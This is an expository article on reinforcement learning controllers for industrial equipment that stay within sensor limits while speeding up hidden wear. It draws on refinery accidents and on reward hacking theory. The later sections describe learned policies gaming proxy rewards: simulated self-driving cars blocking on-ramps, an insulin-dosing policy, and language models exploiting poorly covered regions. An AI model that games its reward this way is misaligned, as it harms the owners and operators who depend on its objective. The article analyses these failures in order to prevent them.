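# Reinforcement learning control of physical systems whose damage accumulates invisibly

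## Learning controllers and the damage that sensors miss

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest total reward over time. Engineers first made it work in games and robotics, and more recently have applied it to industrial equipment, where it chooses the current that charges a battery, the chilled-water temperature of an office building or the valve positions of a chemical plant. The controller must keep sensor readings such as voltage and temperature below set limits. But most equipment reaches the end of its life through gradual wear, not because a reading crossed a limit. Metal cracks under repeated load, pipes corrode, deposits clog heat exchangers, and metallic lithium builds up inside battery cells. Little of this damage shows in the sensor readings, so a controller can stay within every limit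 and still shorten the life of the equipment it runs.

Conventional controllers can do this too, but the risk is greater with a learned one because training searches for whatever earns the most reward within the limits, including ways of running the equipment that no operator has tried.

### The layers of plant control

Suppose a chemical reaction keeps warming the liquid in a tank, and the liquid must stay below 40 °C. A fixed-speed pump pushes cold water through a coil in the tank, and a valve controls the flow.

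The lowest level of the control system consists of the devices that touch the process: a thermometer in the tank, a flow meter on the water line, the valve and the pump's switch. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards institute's handbook on industrial control systems, describes how they form a control loop. The sensor sends a measurement to a controller, which compares it with a target value (the setpoint) and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve or motor, then carries out the command.

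The usual controller at this level is a PID controller, short for proportional-integral-derivative. If the setpoint is 35 °C and the thermometer reads 37 °C, the error e is 2 degrees, and the controller opens the valve by

u(t) = K_P · e(t) + K_I · ∫ e(t) dt + K_D · de(t)/dt

The first term of a PID controller responds to the present error, the second to accumulated error, and the third to how fast the error is changing. An engineer tunes a constant for each term. Dogru notes in *Reinforcement Learning-based Process Control Under Sensory Uncertainty* (2023) that a complex plant can have thousands of these control loops.

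An operator often chooses a setpoint like the 35 °C from a screen. In a large building, a fixed set of rules called the Sequence of Operations commonly does this. Chemical plants often use model predictive control (MPC). For the tank, an MPC controller would use a model to predict the temperature over the next hour, find the cheapest series of cooling actions that keeps the prediction below 40 °C, carry out the first action, and repeat the calculation at the next step. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) places MPC below real-time optimization, which works out the most economical operating point, and above PID loops, which receive setpoints from MPC and move the valves. MPC's weakness is its model, because the quality of the plan depends on the accuracy of the prediction.

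Interlocks are separate from this stack. On the tank, an interlock with a second thermometer might cut off the reaction's feed at 45 °C, whatever the controller is doing. Chemical plants and refineries use a formal version called a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and actuators and brings the process to a safe state when a reading violates a preset threshold. NIST notes that such a system is often independent of the ordinary controls, so that a fault in the controls does not disable it, although some newer designs let the two communicate. This independence does not help with wear, because an interlock trips on a reading such as temperature or pressure, and the tank's interlock has no input for the condition of the pump motor's windings.

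### Where a learned policy enters

A reinforcement learning policy can replace the PID loop and move the valve itself, or it can replace the operator or the MPC controller and send setpoints to the loops below. *Hierarchical RL-MPC for Demand Response Scheduling* (2025) describes both designs. In the direct design, the learned agent outputs the control actions. In the hierarchical design, it outputs setpoints, and an MPC controller with a linear model tracks them by solving a small optimization problem at every step. A more modest option is to keep the existing controller and use learning only to adjust its tuning constants. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reviews many such tuners for PID loops.

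In battery studies, the policy tends to control the equipment directly. In *Filter-Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Battery Fast Charging* (Yuan, Li and Zou, 2026), for example, it outputs the charging current. Controllers for cooling plants tend to send setpoints. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a system from DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane that sends a building's cooling plant a set of twelve actions, some of which are temperature and flow targets and others on/off commands. The building's management system checks each action for safety and can alter it before it reaches the equipment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), which covers the same trials, notes that the agent returns control to the old rules when no available action is safe.

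The level at which a policy acts affects wear. A policy that moves a valve every second can wear out the valve. One that changes a setpoint every five minutes leaves the fast movements to a PID loop whose behavior engineers understand. But if that policy also controls when the machine turns on and off, it can still start and stop it far too often.

Both designs go further than most machine learning in plants today. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance from the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC and their partners, gives examples for each layer of a plant. Most are predictive models that flag anomalies, forecast maintenance or advise operators. Forecasts go through a person before they affect the equipment, but a wrong setpoint may reach it directly.

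### State, action, reward, policy

To turn the tank into a reinforcement learning problem, an engineer has to specify a few things. The *state* is whatever determines how the tank will behave next, such as the temperature of the liquid, the temperature of the cold water and whether the pump is running. The *action* is what the controller chooses at each step, say every five minutes: the valve position and the pump's switch. The *reward* is a number that scores each step. Here it can be the electricity the pump used, with a minus sign; Luo and colleagues used the same reward for a whole chiller plant. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

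r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + …

The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the *discount factor*. It makes rewards count for less the later they come, which keeps an endless sum finite. It also determines how much distant rewards affect training. With five-minute steps and γ = 0.99, a reward loses half its weight in under six hours, and after a week less than two billionths of the weight remains. Raising γ to 0.999 increases the half-life to about two and a half days. With either value, a pump motor that burns out next year has practically no weight, even if the engineer includes the price of a new motor in the reward. Luo and colleagues replaced discounting with a fixed look-ahead window, partly because facility managers find a window easier to understand, but a window of hours or days also excludes a failure next year.

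A controller learning by trial and error on the real tank would try bad actions on it, so engineers in the chemical industry usually train in a simulator for safety. These simulators can be elaborate. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centers, uses one that its makers validated against the operation of the Frontier supercomputer's cooling system. But a simulator includes only the physics its developers put into it. If the simulated tank has equations for heat and flow but none for the motor, the policy can start the pump a million times in training without wearing the motor out. Yuan and colleagues avoided this by training on simulations of a cell's whole life that included a degradation model.

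*Offline reinforcement learning* learns from recorded operating data instead of by trial and error. Luo and colleagues first trained their cooling controller this way, on logs from the building's earlier controller, then retrained it every day on all the data so far, including data from its own operation. A month of operation gave about 10,000 examples. That is a fair number for learning how setpoints affect energy use, but almost useless for learning about wear, because a month is short compared with a chiller's life and the logs typically don't record wear.

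### Hidden damage

Hidden damage is lasting harm to equipment that builds up with use and that no sensor in normal operation reads directly. It accumulates, so a single step adds an amount too small to notice and thousands of steps add up to a failure. It is mostly irreversible: going easy on the equipment afterwards slows further damage and does not undo what is there. And people find it only when they open the equipment for inspection, run a special test, or have a breakdown. Five kinds recur in batteries, cooling systems and chemical plants:

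- *Lithium plating*: in fast or cold charging, metallic lithium deposits on the surface of a battery's negative electrode instead of entering it, which costs capacity and can make the cell unsafe.
- *Fatigue*: repeated loading or heating grows cracks in a part at stresses well below those that would break it at once.
- *Corrosion*: chemical attack thins the wall of a pipe or vessel, often from the inside.
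- *Fouling*: scale, sediment or biological growth coats a heat-transfer surface, so that the equipment moves less heat for the same effort.
- *Catalyst ageing*: heat, contaminants or carbon deposits take away a catalyst's active surface, and the reaction slows.

These kinds of damage differ in how hidden and how permanent they are. Fouling shows up indirectly in temperatures and flows, and cleaning can remove much of it. Plants can regenerate some catalysts. Lithium plating is measurable in principle. It becomes likely when the anode overpotential, a voltage at the negative electrode, falls too low, and an extra reference electrode inside the cell can measure that voltage. Yuan and colleagues call this electrode impractical for commercial cells, so the quantity that matters most for plating can be measured in the laboratory but not in a car.

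When process control research deals with ageing at all, it often treats it as an outside disturbance. Devarakonda and colleagues review a simulated reactor study by Wang and Ricardez-Sandoval in which the catalyst lost activity over time. A learned tuner adjusted PID constants to keep the reactor on target and was scored on tracking error. This is useful, but it leaves open whether the controller's own actions make the catalyst age faster.

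### The problem in symbols

Let x(t) be the true state of the plant at step t, a(t) the action, and D(t) the damage so far, on a scale where 0 is new and 1 is the end of life. Then

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(x(t), a(t))

where g is the damage that one step adds. If the damage is irreversible, g is never negative. The controller receives the readings

y(t) = h(x(t))

and D is not among them. What it has instead is a *proxy limit*,

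y(t) ≤ y_max

which is a limit on a measured quantity that stands in for a limit on D. (Strictly, D is part of the state as well, since a worn pump moves less water. The equations leave that feedback out.)

As an invented example, suppose that each start of the tank's pump uses up 1/50,000 of the motor's life and that nothing else harms the motor. Under the old PID loop, the pump runs for hours at a time and starts four times a day, so the motor lasts 34 years. But pumping against a half-closed valve wastes electricity. Running the pump at full flow for five minutes and then switching it off for five can give about the same cooling with less electricity, so a policy rewarded for saving electricity is likely to learn this cycle. The pump then starts 144 times a day, and the motor lasts 347 days. If the tank is large, its temperature hardly changes in five minutes, and the thermometer reading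 never comes near 40 °C.

What does the proxy limit guarantee, then? Let g_max be the most damage that any single step can add while the readings stay within the limit. After T steps,

D(T) ≤ D(0) + T · g_max

and the limit on its own promises nothing better. For the tank, g_max is one start per step, which gives a guaranteed life of 174 days (a little pessimistic, because the pump has to stop before it can start again). The old controller lasted 34 years under the same limit because its way of running kept it far from g_max. The limit did only part of the protecting, and the operating routine did the rest.

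The sum of g over the equipment's intended life is what matters, so a limit would apply to that sum, the *damage budget*. The budget usually has to be larger than zero. For example, Yuan and colleagues deliberately set no strict limit on anode overpotential because some plating may be unavoidable with certain battery chemistries at the charging speeds users want.

### Partial observability

Most reinforcement learning theory assumes a Markov decision process, in which the present state and action are enough to predict the next state. With D and parts of x missing from the readings, the tank is a *partially observable* Markov decision process. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) defines such a process with two probability laws. One governs how the plant moves from state to state, and the other,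 the observation model, generates observations from those states. The controller receives only the observations, so its policy has to use the whole history of readings and actions rather than just the latest reading. Controllers commonly compress this history into a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states the plant might be in. Kalman filters and recurrent neural networks can compute estimates of this kind. Working systems often skip this step. The "state" in the cooling system of Luo and colleagues is a list of 50 sensor measurements, and they say in a footnote that it is not necessarily a state in the strict sense.

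History helps only if it carries information about the damage. Sometimes damage changes the readings, as when a battery's capacity falls, but the change can be small. Yuan and colleagues tested their charger with noise of 2% and 5% in its estimate of the battery's state of health, which is its present capacity as a fraction of the original. A cell that drops from 100% to 80% over 1,000 charges loses 0.02 percentage points per charge, a hundredth of the 2% noise. No one could tell from one such estimate whether last night's charge did harm. A controller can also estimate damage by adding up g step by step from the recorded actions, as in counting pump starts. This requires a formula for g, and any error from the formula accumulates in the total until an inspection corrects it.

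Better information is also not enough. A policy rewarded only for saving electricity would keep cycling the pump even with a perfect reading of D, because its objective does not penalize D.

### What a constrained Markov decision process constrains

The standard way to write limits into reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process. Each step produces a cost c alongside the reward r, and the task is to

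maximize E[ Σ γᵗ r(t) ] subject to E[ Σ γ_cᵗ c(t) ] ≤ d

where E is the expected value, γ_c is the discount factor for costs and d is the cost limit. *SGPC* (2026), a recent paper on training safe policies, still starts from this form, with one discount factor for both sums. It looks made for the purpose: let c be the damage per step g, and let d be the damage budget.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lays out a scheme in which the environment supplies the cost signal c, just as it supplies the reward. A simulator with a wear model can do that, but a real plant cannot unless someone has built an estimate of g. Engineers do have the proxy limit, so the natural choice is to set c to 1 whenever a reading exceeds y_max and to 0 otherwise. The policy that ruins the pump in 347 days then has a total cost of zero and fully satisfies the constraint.

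Discounting is also a problem because it gives later damage less weight, although damage from the first year and the tenth counts equally towards failure. With γ_c = 0.99, constant damage per step never adds up to more than 100 times the damage from one step, however long the equipment runs. With five-minute steps, that is the damage from a little over eight hours of operation. A damage budget therefore needs an undiscounted sum over the equipment's intended life, which is about a million steps for ten years.

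Limiting the expected number of failures can also be inadequate, because a limit of 0.1 allows a policy under which nine pumps in ten run for years and the tenth fails early. That may be acceptable to the owner of ten thousand cheap pumps, but it should not be to the owner of a single reactor. Bloor and colleagues remark that satisfying constraints in expectation is typically insufficient for most engineering systems, and *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) notes that a constraint averaged over trajectories can leave particular states unsafe.

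*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven versions of the constraint, and two of the stricter ones correspond closely to the quantities above. Both require a cost to stay below a threshold with probability 1. The first applies this to the cost at every step, which is the form of a proxy limit. The second applies it to the accumulated cost, which, without discounting, is the form of a damage budget. The mathematics for limiting hidden damage is therefore available, but g is still missing.

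Wachi and colleagues also note that conventional algorithms assume a suitable policy can get from any state to any other. Damage violates this assumption. One proposed remedy is to allow only actions after which the system can return to its safe starting state. Applied literally to D, that rule would forbid running the equipment at all, because no ordinary action lowers D.

Even proxy limits are hard to guarantee on a real plant. Luo and colleagues could guarantee the limits on the controller's actions, because it never sends a setpoint outside the allowed range. They found it impossible to guarantee the limits on future readings, which had to be enforced using a learned prediction, and they tolerated some small violations.

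### The same problem in four sectors

The symbols stand for different things in different industries. In a battery, the action is a current, and the whole plant is small enough to hold in one hand. *DCoPilot* (2026) describes a typical air-cooled data center as having chillers, cooling towers, and air-conditioning units in the server rooms, with setpoints that maintain the operating temperature.

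| Sector | What the policy controls | What is limited | What is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries | Charging current | Terminal voltage, current, temperature | Lithium plating and other ageing inside the cell |
| Buildings | Water temperature and flow setpoints; chillers and pumps on or off | Setpoint ranges, water and room temperatures | Wear from starts and stops, fouling of heat exchangers |
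| Data centers | Setpoints of air-conditioning units, chillers, cooling towers or liquid-cooling loops | Air, coolant and server temperatures | Fatigue from temperature swings, corrosion, wear of pumps and fans |
| Chemical plants | Temperature, flow and level setpoints, or valve positions | Temperature, pressure, level, product quality | Corrosion, fatigue, fouling, catalyst ageing |

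## How a plant can stay within its limits and wear out faster

A controller can shorten the life of equipment in several ways while staying within every proxy limit. Each needs its own check, since an engineer who finds one may still miss the others. Most predate machine learning, and the two best-documented cases below come from refineries run by people.

### Different damage behind the same readings

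In August 2012 a pipe carrying hot oil burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, after sulfur compounds in the oil had slowly thinned its wall. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Investigation Report* (2015) traced the cause to the steel. The burst pipe contained 0.01% silicon. The elbow directly upstream contained 0.16% and had thinned far less, although the same oil had flowed through both. Carbon steel with under 0.10% silicon can corrode up to 16 times as fast as steel with more. No thermometer or flow meter on the line could have distinguished the two pieces.

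In the previous section's notation, two plant states x₁ and x₂ give the same reading, h(x₁) = h(x₂), but different damage per step, g(x₁, a) ≠ g(x₂, a). If the readings have always matched, a policy has to act the same way in both states, however long it trains. A limit that leaves a wide margin for the elbow can be far too loose for the pipe.

Extra measurements help only if they are taken where the damage occurs. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Interim Investigation Report* (2013), the line had 24 points for checking wall thickness, but none was on the piece that burst. Inspectors usually put them on elbows and fittings, which tend to contain more silicon. A 2002 inspection found accelerated corrosion in the piece that later failed, but nobody added a measuring point there. Managers relied on data from the fittings when they rejected recommendations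 to replace the line.

An engineer can check for this by inspecting several parts that have had the same sensor history. If their damage differs by more than the inspection error, the readings do not determine the damage, and the limit has to suit the most damaged part. At Richmond this would have meant measuring every component, which Chevron's metallurgists recommended in 2009 and the refinery did not do. Whole machines can differ too. *Reinforcement learning for condition-based control of gas turbine engines* (Sanusi, Mills and colleagues) describes engines whose fuel efficiency and constraints degrade differently from one engine to the next, so a limit fitted to one may not suit another.

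### Running at the limit

If reward rises with temperature, any optimizer does best at the highest permitted temperature. *Under the Hood with MPC* (Hebert, 2012) quotes a systems integrator who uses advanced process control to push plants "against its multiple constraints simultaneously and continuously" and considers this a huge benefit to clients. ABB, which sells such controllers, lists a similar advantage of model predictive control (MPC), which is that steadier readings let engineers choose setpoints closer to performance boundaries. Human operators tend to keep some distance from the limits because readings fluctuate and alarms are a nuisance. A reinforcement learning policy keeps that distance only if its reward or constraints make it worthwhile.

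The distance can matter a great deal, because heat speeds up the chemical reactions behind many kinds of ageing. The usual formula is the Arrhenius law,

rate = A · exp(−E / (R·T))

where T is the absolute temperature, R is the gas constant, and A and E are constants of the reaction. When E is about 74 kJ/mol, the rate doubles between 80 and 90 °C. Engineers often simplify this to a doubling for every 10 °C.

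As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a part ages by this doubling rule and has a limit of 90 °C. Operators kept it at 75 °C for 95% of the time and at 90 °C for the other 5%. A learned policy keeps it at 90 °C all the time. Taking the damage rate at 90 °C as 1, the rate at 75 °C is 2^(−1.5), or 0.354, and the operators' average is

0.95 × 0.354 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.386

| | Time at 75 °C | Time at 90 °C | Average damage rate | Life |
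|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 95% | 5% | 0.386 | 20 years |
| Policy | 0% | 100% | 1 | 7.7 years |

Neither controller breaks the limit, but damage runs 2.6 times as fast under the policy.

An engineer can check for this without a damage model by plotting how much time each reading spends at each distance from its limit, under the old controller and under the new one. A shift towards the limit shows that the plant has lost whatever protection the distance gave, but it does not prove faster wear, since some limits have nothing to do with wear.

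### A limit on each moment when damage is a sum

The 90 °C limit restricts how hot the part may get, but not how long it stays that hot. In the illustration, the operators spent 5% of their time at the limit and did 13% of their damage there, which the part could easily tolerate. A steady 76.3 °C would have given the same 20-year life, so lowering the limit to 76 °C would protect the part under any controller. But it would also forbid the hour or so a day at 90 °C that the operators may have needed. A limit on accumulated damage would allow that hour while still preventing a full year at 90 °C.

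Refineries already allow for time in part. The American Petroleum Institute (API) has a recommended practice for *integrity operating windows*, which are limits on the variables that drive corrosion and other damage. According to the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2020), exceeding a "critical" limit can cause rapid corrosion, so plants often attach an alarm to it. Exceeding a "standard" limit causes damage only over an extended period, which leaves time to plan a response. Operators only track "informational" variables, which they cannot readily control. But even with a standard limit, time is considered only once the reading exceeds the limit, and the reading for the part in the illustration never does.

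Engineers can check for this cause by adding up g over the logged readings of both controllers, using the best damage formula available, and comparing the totals. The ratio is more reliable than either total because unknown constants cancel. In the illustration, the factor of 2.6 does not depend on how long the part lasts. It does depend on how steeply ageing rises with temperature, but the conclusion would be the same if damage doubled every 8 °C (a factor of 3.2) or every 12 °C (a factor of 2.2).

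### Damage that moves to something without a limit

A policy can also reduce a quantity that has a limit by increasing another that doesn't. The tank's pump motor in the previous section failed this way because its temperature was limited but its number of starts was not.

Fatigue offers a less obvious example. Engineers commonly add up fatigue with Miner's rule,

D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …

where n₁ is the number of cycles of one size that the part has been through and N₁ is the number of such cycles that would break it. The part should fail when D reaches about 1. The rule ignores the order in which the cycles come, so real parts can fail some way above or below 1, but it is adequate for comparing two controllers.

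For a second illustration, also with invented numbers, let the fatigue from one cycle grow with the fourth power of the temperature swing. The old controller puts a heat exchanger through two swings of 10 °C a day. The new policy switches equipment every few minutes and produces 96 swings of 5 °C. The daily fatigue, in arbitrary units, is

- old controller: 2 × 10⁴ = 20,000
- policy: 96 × 5⁴ = 60,000

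Fatigue triples. If the average temperature is 80 °C in both cases, the peak falls from 85 to 82.5 °C, so anyone watching the temperature limit would conclude that the policy reduces wear on the exchanger. Fatigue would be unchanged at 32 small swings a day.

This result is more sensitive to the damage formula than the heat-ageing result. With an exponent of 5, the policy still does 1.5 times as much damage as the old controller, but with an exponent of 6 it does only 0.75 times as much. An engineer needs fatigue data for the actual material and joint before saying which controller is better.

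Better knowledge of the plant does not remove such trade-offs. *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Park and Kim, 2026) studies hydropower stations that store energy by pumping water uphill and must follow a power schedule closely. It finds that a single controller pursuing both close tracking and low wear can improve tracking only by increasing wear, even when it has a full model of the plant and can look ahead.

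Existing limits also have known gaps. According to API, the windows in the recommended practice typically cover only fixed equipment, so a refinery's pumps and compressors may have none unless the site extends them. API's *Integrity Operating Windows* (2021) adds that some damage comes from short upsets and start-ups, which plants typically control through materials, design and procedures rather than windows. For example, stainless steel equipment can crack at low points during start-up, and plants prevent this by draining and drying the system beforehand. Those procedures were written for a certain number of start-ups, and a policy that shuts units down more often can exceed that number without crossing any limit.

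Engineers can check for faster wear by listing every part, fixed or moving, that the policy's actions can wear, then recording the daily starts, valve travel and number of temperature cycles of each size under both controllers. Rainflow counting, a standard algorithm, extracts the cycles from an irregular temperature record.

### A link that held only under the old conditions

Every proxy limit is based on an observed link between a reading and damage. That link was observed on particular equipment run in a particular way, and it can fail when the equipment or the way it is run differs.

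In April 2010 a heat exchanger ruptured at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, and the explosion and fire killed seven workers. Hydrogen at high temperature and pressure had filled the carbon steel with tiny cracks. To avoid this kind of attack, refineries consult the Nelson curves, which show the safe combinations of temperature and hydrogen pressure for each type of steel. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Catastrophic Rupture of Heat Exchanger* (2014) reconstructed the conditions by computer and estimated that the ruptured section had operated below the curve for carbon steel, where the industry considered it safe.

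The exchanger's position below the curve is an estimate, because Tesoro did not monitor the actual conditions in it and the company's outside experts relied mostly on design values. A hotter section, which had a protective stainless steel lining, was probably above the carbon steel curve at times, but the damage was in the cooler, unlined part.

This could happen because of how engineers draw the curves. They place each curve below the failures that companies voluntarily report, as a later safety alert from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board describes. Conditions with no reported failures may be safe, but it may also be that few plants have run under them for long, or that nobody reported what they found. The 2016 edition of the standard listed 13 new failures below the existing carbon steel curve and added a lower curve for steel that isn't heat-treated after welding. The new curve still allows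 some of the conditions that the Board estimated for the Tesoro exchanger.

A limit's link to damage can also weaken while the limit stays the same. AIChE notes that many refinery units now run at higher throughputs than their designers intended, often on quite different feeds. Chevron's corrosion manual, quoted in the Board's interim report, warned that temperature or sulfur content can rise gradually and multiply the corrosion rate, and that a pipe can then fail before anyone recognizes the change. Operating conditions at Richmond and Anacortes had years to drift from those on which the limits were based, but a learned policy can move a plant into a new operating region within weeks of taking over. A damage formula fitted to new parts may also fail to describe worn ones. Battery studies, covered in the next section, can test this by following a cell through its whole life.

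An engineer can check whether the data used to set a limit cover the policy's behavior by plotting the operating points in those data alongside the ones the policy visits, separately for new and old equipment. Where the policy operates outside the range of the data, only an early inspection will show whether staying within the limit still limits wear.

### Discounting

The last cause lies in the objective. The previous section gave the weight of a single distant reward under discounting. A more convenient measure of how far ahead a policy looks is the *effective horizon*, which comes from adding up all the weights:

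S = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …

Multiplying by γ removes the first term, so γS = S − 1, and therefore

S = 1 / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor γ, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to the same total as 1/(1 − γ) steps of that reward without discounting. With γ = 0.995 that is 200 steps, or 67 minutes if the controller acts every 20 seconds. A reward 200 steps away has 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

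Hidden damage takes years to matter. With 20-second steps, an effective horizon of one year requires a discount factor of γ = 0.9999994. Each return then sums noisy rewards over more than a million steps, so it is hard to determine during training which action changed the return.

Discounting matters more the later a penalty arrives. A replacement cost incurred only when the equipment fails is discounted to almost nothing, as with the pump motor in the previous section. If the reward instead penalizes each step for the damage done in that step, discounting does little harm (a later section on design covers this). Whether discounting is a problem can be judged by comparing the delay between an action and its penalty with 1/(1 − γ) times the length of a step.

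### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Several of these causes are examples of *Goodhart's law*, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Machine learning researchers call it *reward hacking* when a policy scores well on the reward it trains on, the *proxy reward*, but does badly on what its designers wanted, the *true reward*. For a plant, the proxy reward might be the negative of the electricity bill, and the true reward would also subtract the cost of the damage.

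A policy that wears out equipment is reward hacking only if the damage costs more than the policy saves. The policy that cycled the tank's pump added 140 starts a day, which used up 0.0028 of a motor. If a motor costs $10,000 to replace, that is $28 a day. An owner who saves $40 a day on electricity should accept the wear and buy a new motor every year, if a failure does no other harm. If the savings are only $15 a day, the owner loses $13 a day, but the loss doesn't appear on the electricity bill.

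Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π under two reward functions. The two are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

so that switching policies improves one score and worsens the other. The owner who saves $15 a day has such a pair, namely the old PID loop and the cycling policy.

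Leaving something out of the reward is sometimes harmless. In an example from the same paper, a robot cleans three equally important rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning two of them is unhackable, but a proxy that rewards cleaning only one, the attic, is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Roughly, the omitted items must together matter less than any single item that remains. For a plant, the unmeasured damage would have to matter less than the smallest saving that could change the policy's behavior.

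The main theorem is that an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Few proxies meet this condition. The theorem holds because a policy's total reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward there times the number of (discounted) visits, which makes it linear in the visit counts. Two non-constant linear functions on a region with volume either rank all its points alike or rank some pair in opposite orders. The same argument applies to the set of policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, because that set also has volume. For a finite set of policies, some useful unhackable proxy always exists, but it need not be the electricity bill. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and stress that training will not necessarily hack a hackable proxy.

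Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a definition of reward hacking that is closer to how engineers choose proxies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. The proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions visited by a *base policy*, which for a plant would be the old controller. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

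One test used a simulator in which a few self-driving cars regulate traffic among human drivers. Under normal driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable proxy. The trained cars blocked the highway on-ramps, which let highway traffic flow freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The true reward fell to about 25 times as far below zero as under the base policy. Another test, on insulin dosing, resembles hidden damage more closely. A policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range.

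Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a lower bound on how the true reward changes:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, and χ² measures how much the new policy's distribution of states and actions differs from the base policy's. For the tank, the old controller started the pump in 4 of the day's 288 steps and stopped it in 4, while the cycling policy does each in 144. Calculated from the pump's switching alone, χ² is 35. With a correlation of 0.9, the cycling policy would have to cut average electricity use by 2.6 of the old controller's standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement.

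A high correlation is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the old controller so rarely started the pump. Suppose that the damage from one start costs as much as the usual step-to-step variation in electricity cost, and that starts are otherwise unrelated to electricity use. The correlation is then still about 0.99, even though the cycling policy starts the pump every second step and so causes damage costing half of that variation per step on average. If the damage from a start cost ten times as much, the correlation would fall to about 0.65, making the problem easier to notice. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a small example with the same structure. A system picks among three options with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The correlation between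 value and score works out at 0.88, but an optimizer picks the rare third option, which has the highest score and the lowest value.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy against the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. In five simulated environments, their policies did better in the worst case than those of Laidlaw and colleagues. Their analysis also shows that, under any such method, the correlation does not constrain the true reward for states and actions that the base policy never visited, so the reward there can be arbitrarily bad. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same mechanism in language models, where strong optimization pushes outputs into regions that the training data barely covered.

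How much harm optimization does also depends on how extreme the proxy's errors can get. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that optimizing a proxy remains useful when the true goal takes more extreme values than the error does. When the error takes the more extreme values, further optimization becomes useless and then harmful. Plants seem closer to the harmful case, because electricity savings can't exceed the bill, while damage rises exponentially with temperature or with the fourth power of a swing's size, at least until an interlock trips.

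*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that optimizing a proxy can improve on current performance if the optimizer's capabilities are sufficiently constrained, but that a sufficiently capable optimizer causes catastrophe under almost any proxy. A controller that can choose only a dozen setpoints within fixed ranges is constrained, but whether it is constrained enough depends on the damage those setpoints can do.

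### Which assumptions hold for a physical plant

Skalse and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the present state and action. Heat ageing fits this assumption because the damage in each step depends on the temperature in that step. Fatigue does not fit directly, because a cycle takes many steps to complete, but an engineer can make it fit by adding the last temperature peak and trough to the state.

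They also assume a finite number of states and actions, which is harmless here because sensors and valves have limited resolution. A more serious mismatch is that a plant's policy cannot respond to unmeasured damage. If the damage D is part of the state, the policies that ignore D have no volume in the space of all policies, so the main theorem does not apply to them. The definition of hackability still applies, and to show that a plant's proxy is hackable, it is enough to find two feasible controllers where one has the lower electricity bill and the other has the lower full cost.

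Plants satisfy one assumption of Laidlaw and colleagues unusually well, because they have a real base policy, often with years of logs. But they usually lack r, because computing it requires the true reward, which includes damage that nobody recorded. Inspection reports allow a rough estimate of r at best.

The lower bound has two further weaknesses for equipment that lasts decades. It is a bound on discounted reward, so with γ = 0.995 and 20-second steps it guarantees an improvement only over roughly the next hour. And if the state includes the damage D, logs from a young plant contain no data from worn equipment, so the bound does not cover the years in which failures happen.

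### When well-chosen limits are enough

Engineers can fairly argue that limits with safety margins have protected plants for decades, and that a controller that stays within them is safe by design. According to Inspectioneering (2018), a trade journal for plant inspectors, operating within the limits should bring predictable and reasonably low degradation. AIChE says that most refineries and many of their process units are well beyond their design lives.

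This reply holds when the limit alone guarantees the intended life. The previous section's bound shows that no controller can wear the equipment out early if the worst damage per step within the limits, multiplied by the number of steps in the intended life, stays below 1. A designer who assumed continuous operation at the limit has met this condition. In the heat-ageing illustration, a limit of 76 °C meets it, but a limit of 90 °C does not. The condition must hold for every kind of damage the controller can cause, including pump and valve wear, and the readings must represent the part that wears fastest.

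The margin also has to be larger than the error in the evidence behind the limit. After the Anacortes accident, Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) advised keeping the steels at risk more than 28 °C and 3.5 bar below the new Nelson curve. Such a margin works only if the operator measures the actual conditions. Tesoro's own procedures required an inspection for hydrogen attack whenever an exchanger ran within 25 °F (14 °C) of the curve, but the company used design temperatures instead of measured ones.

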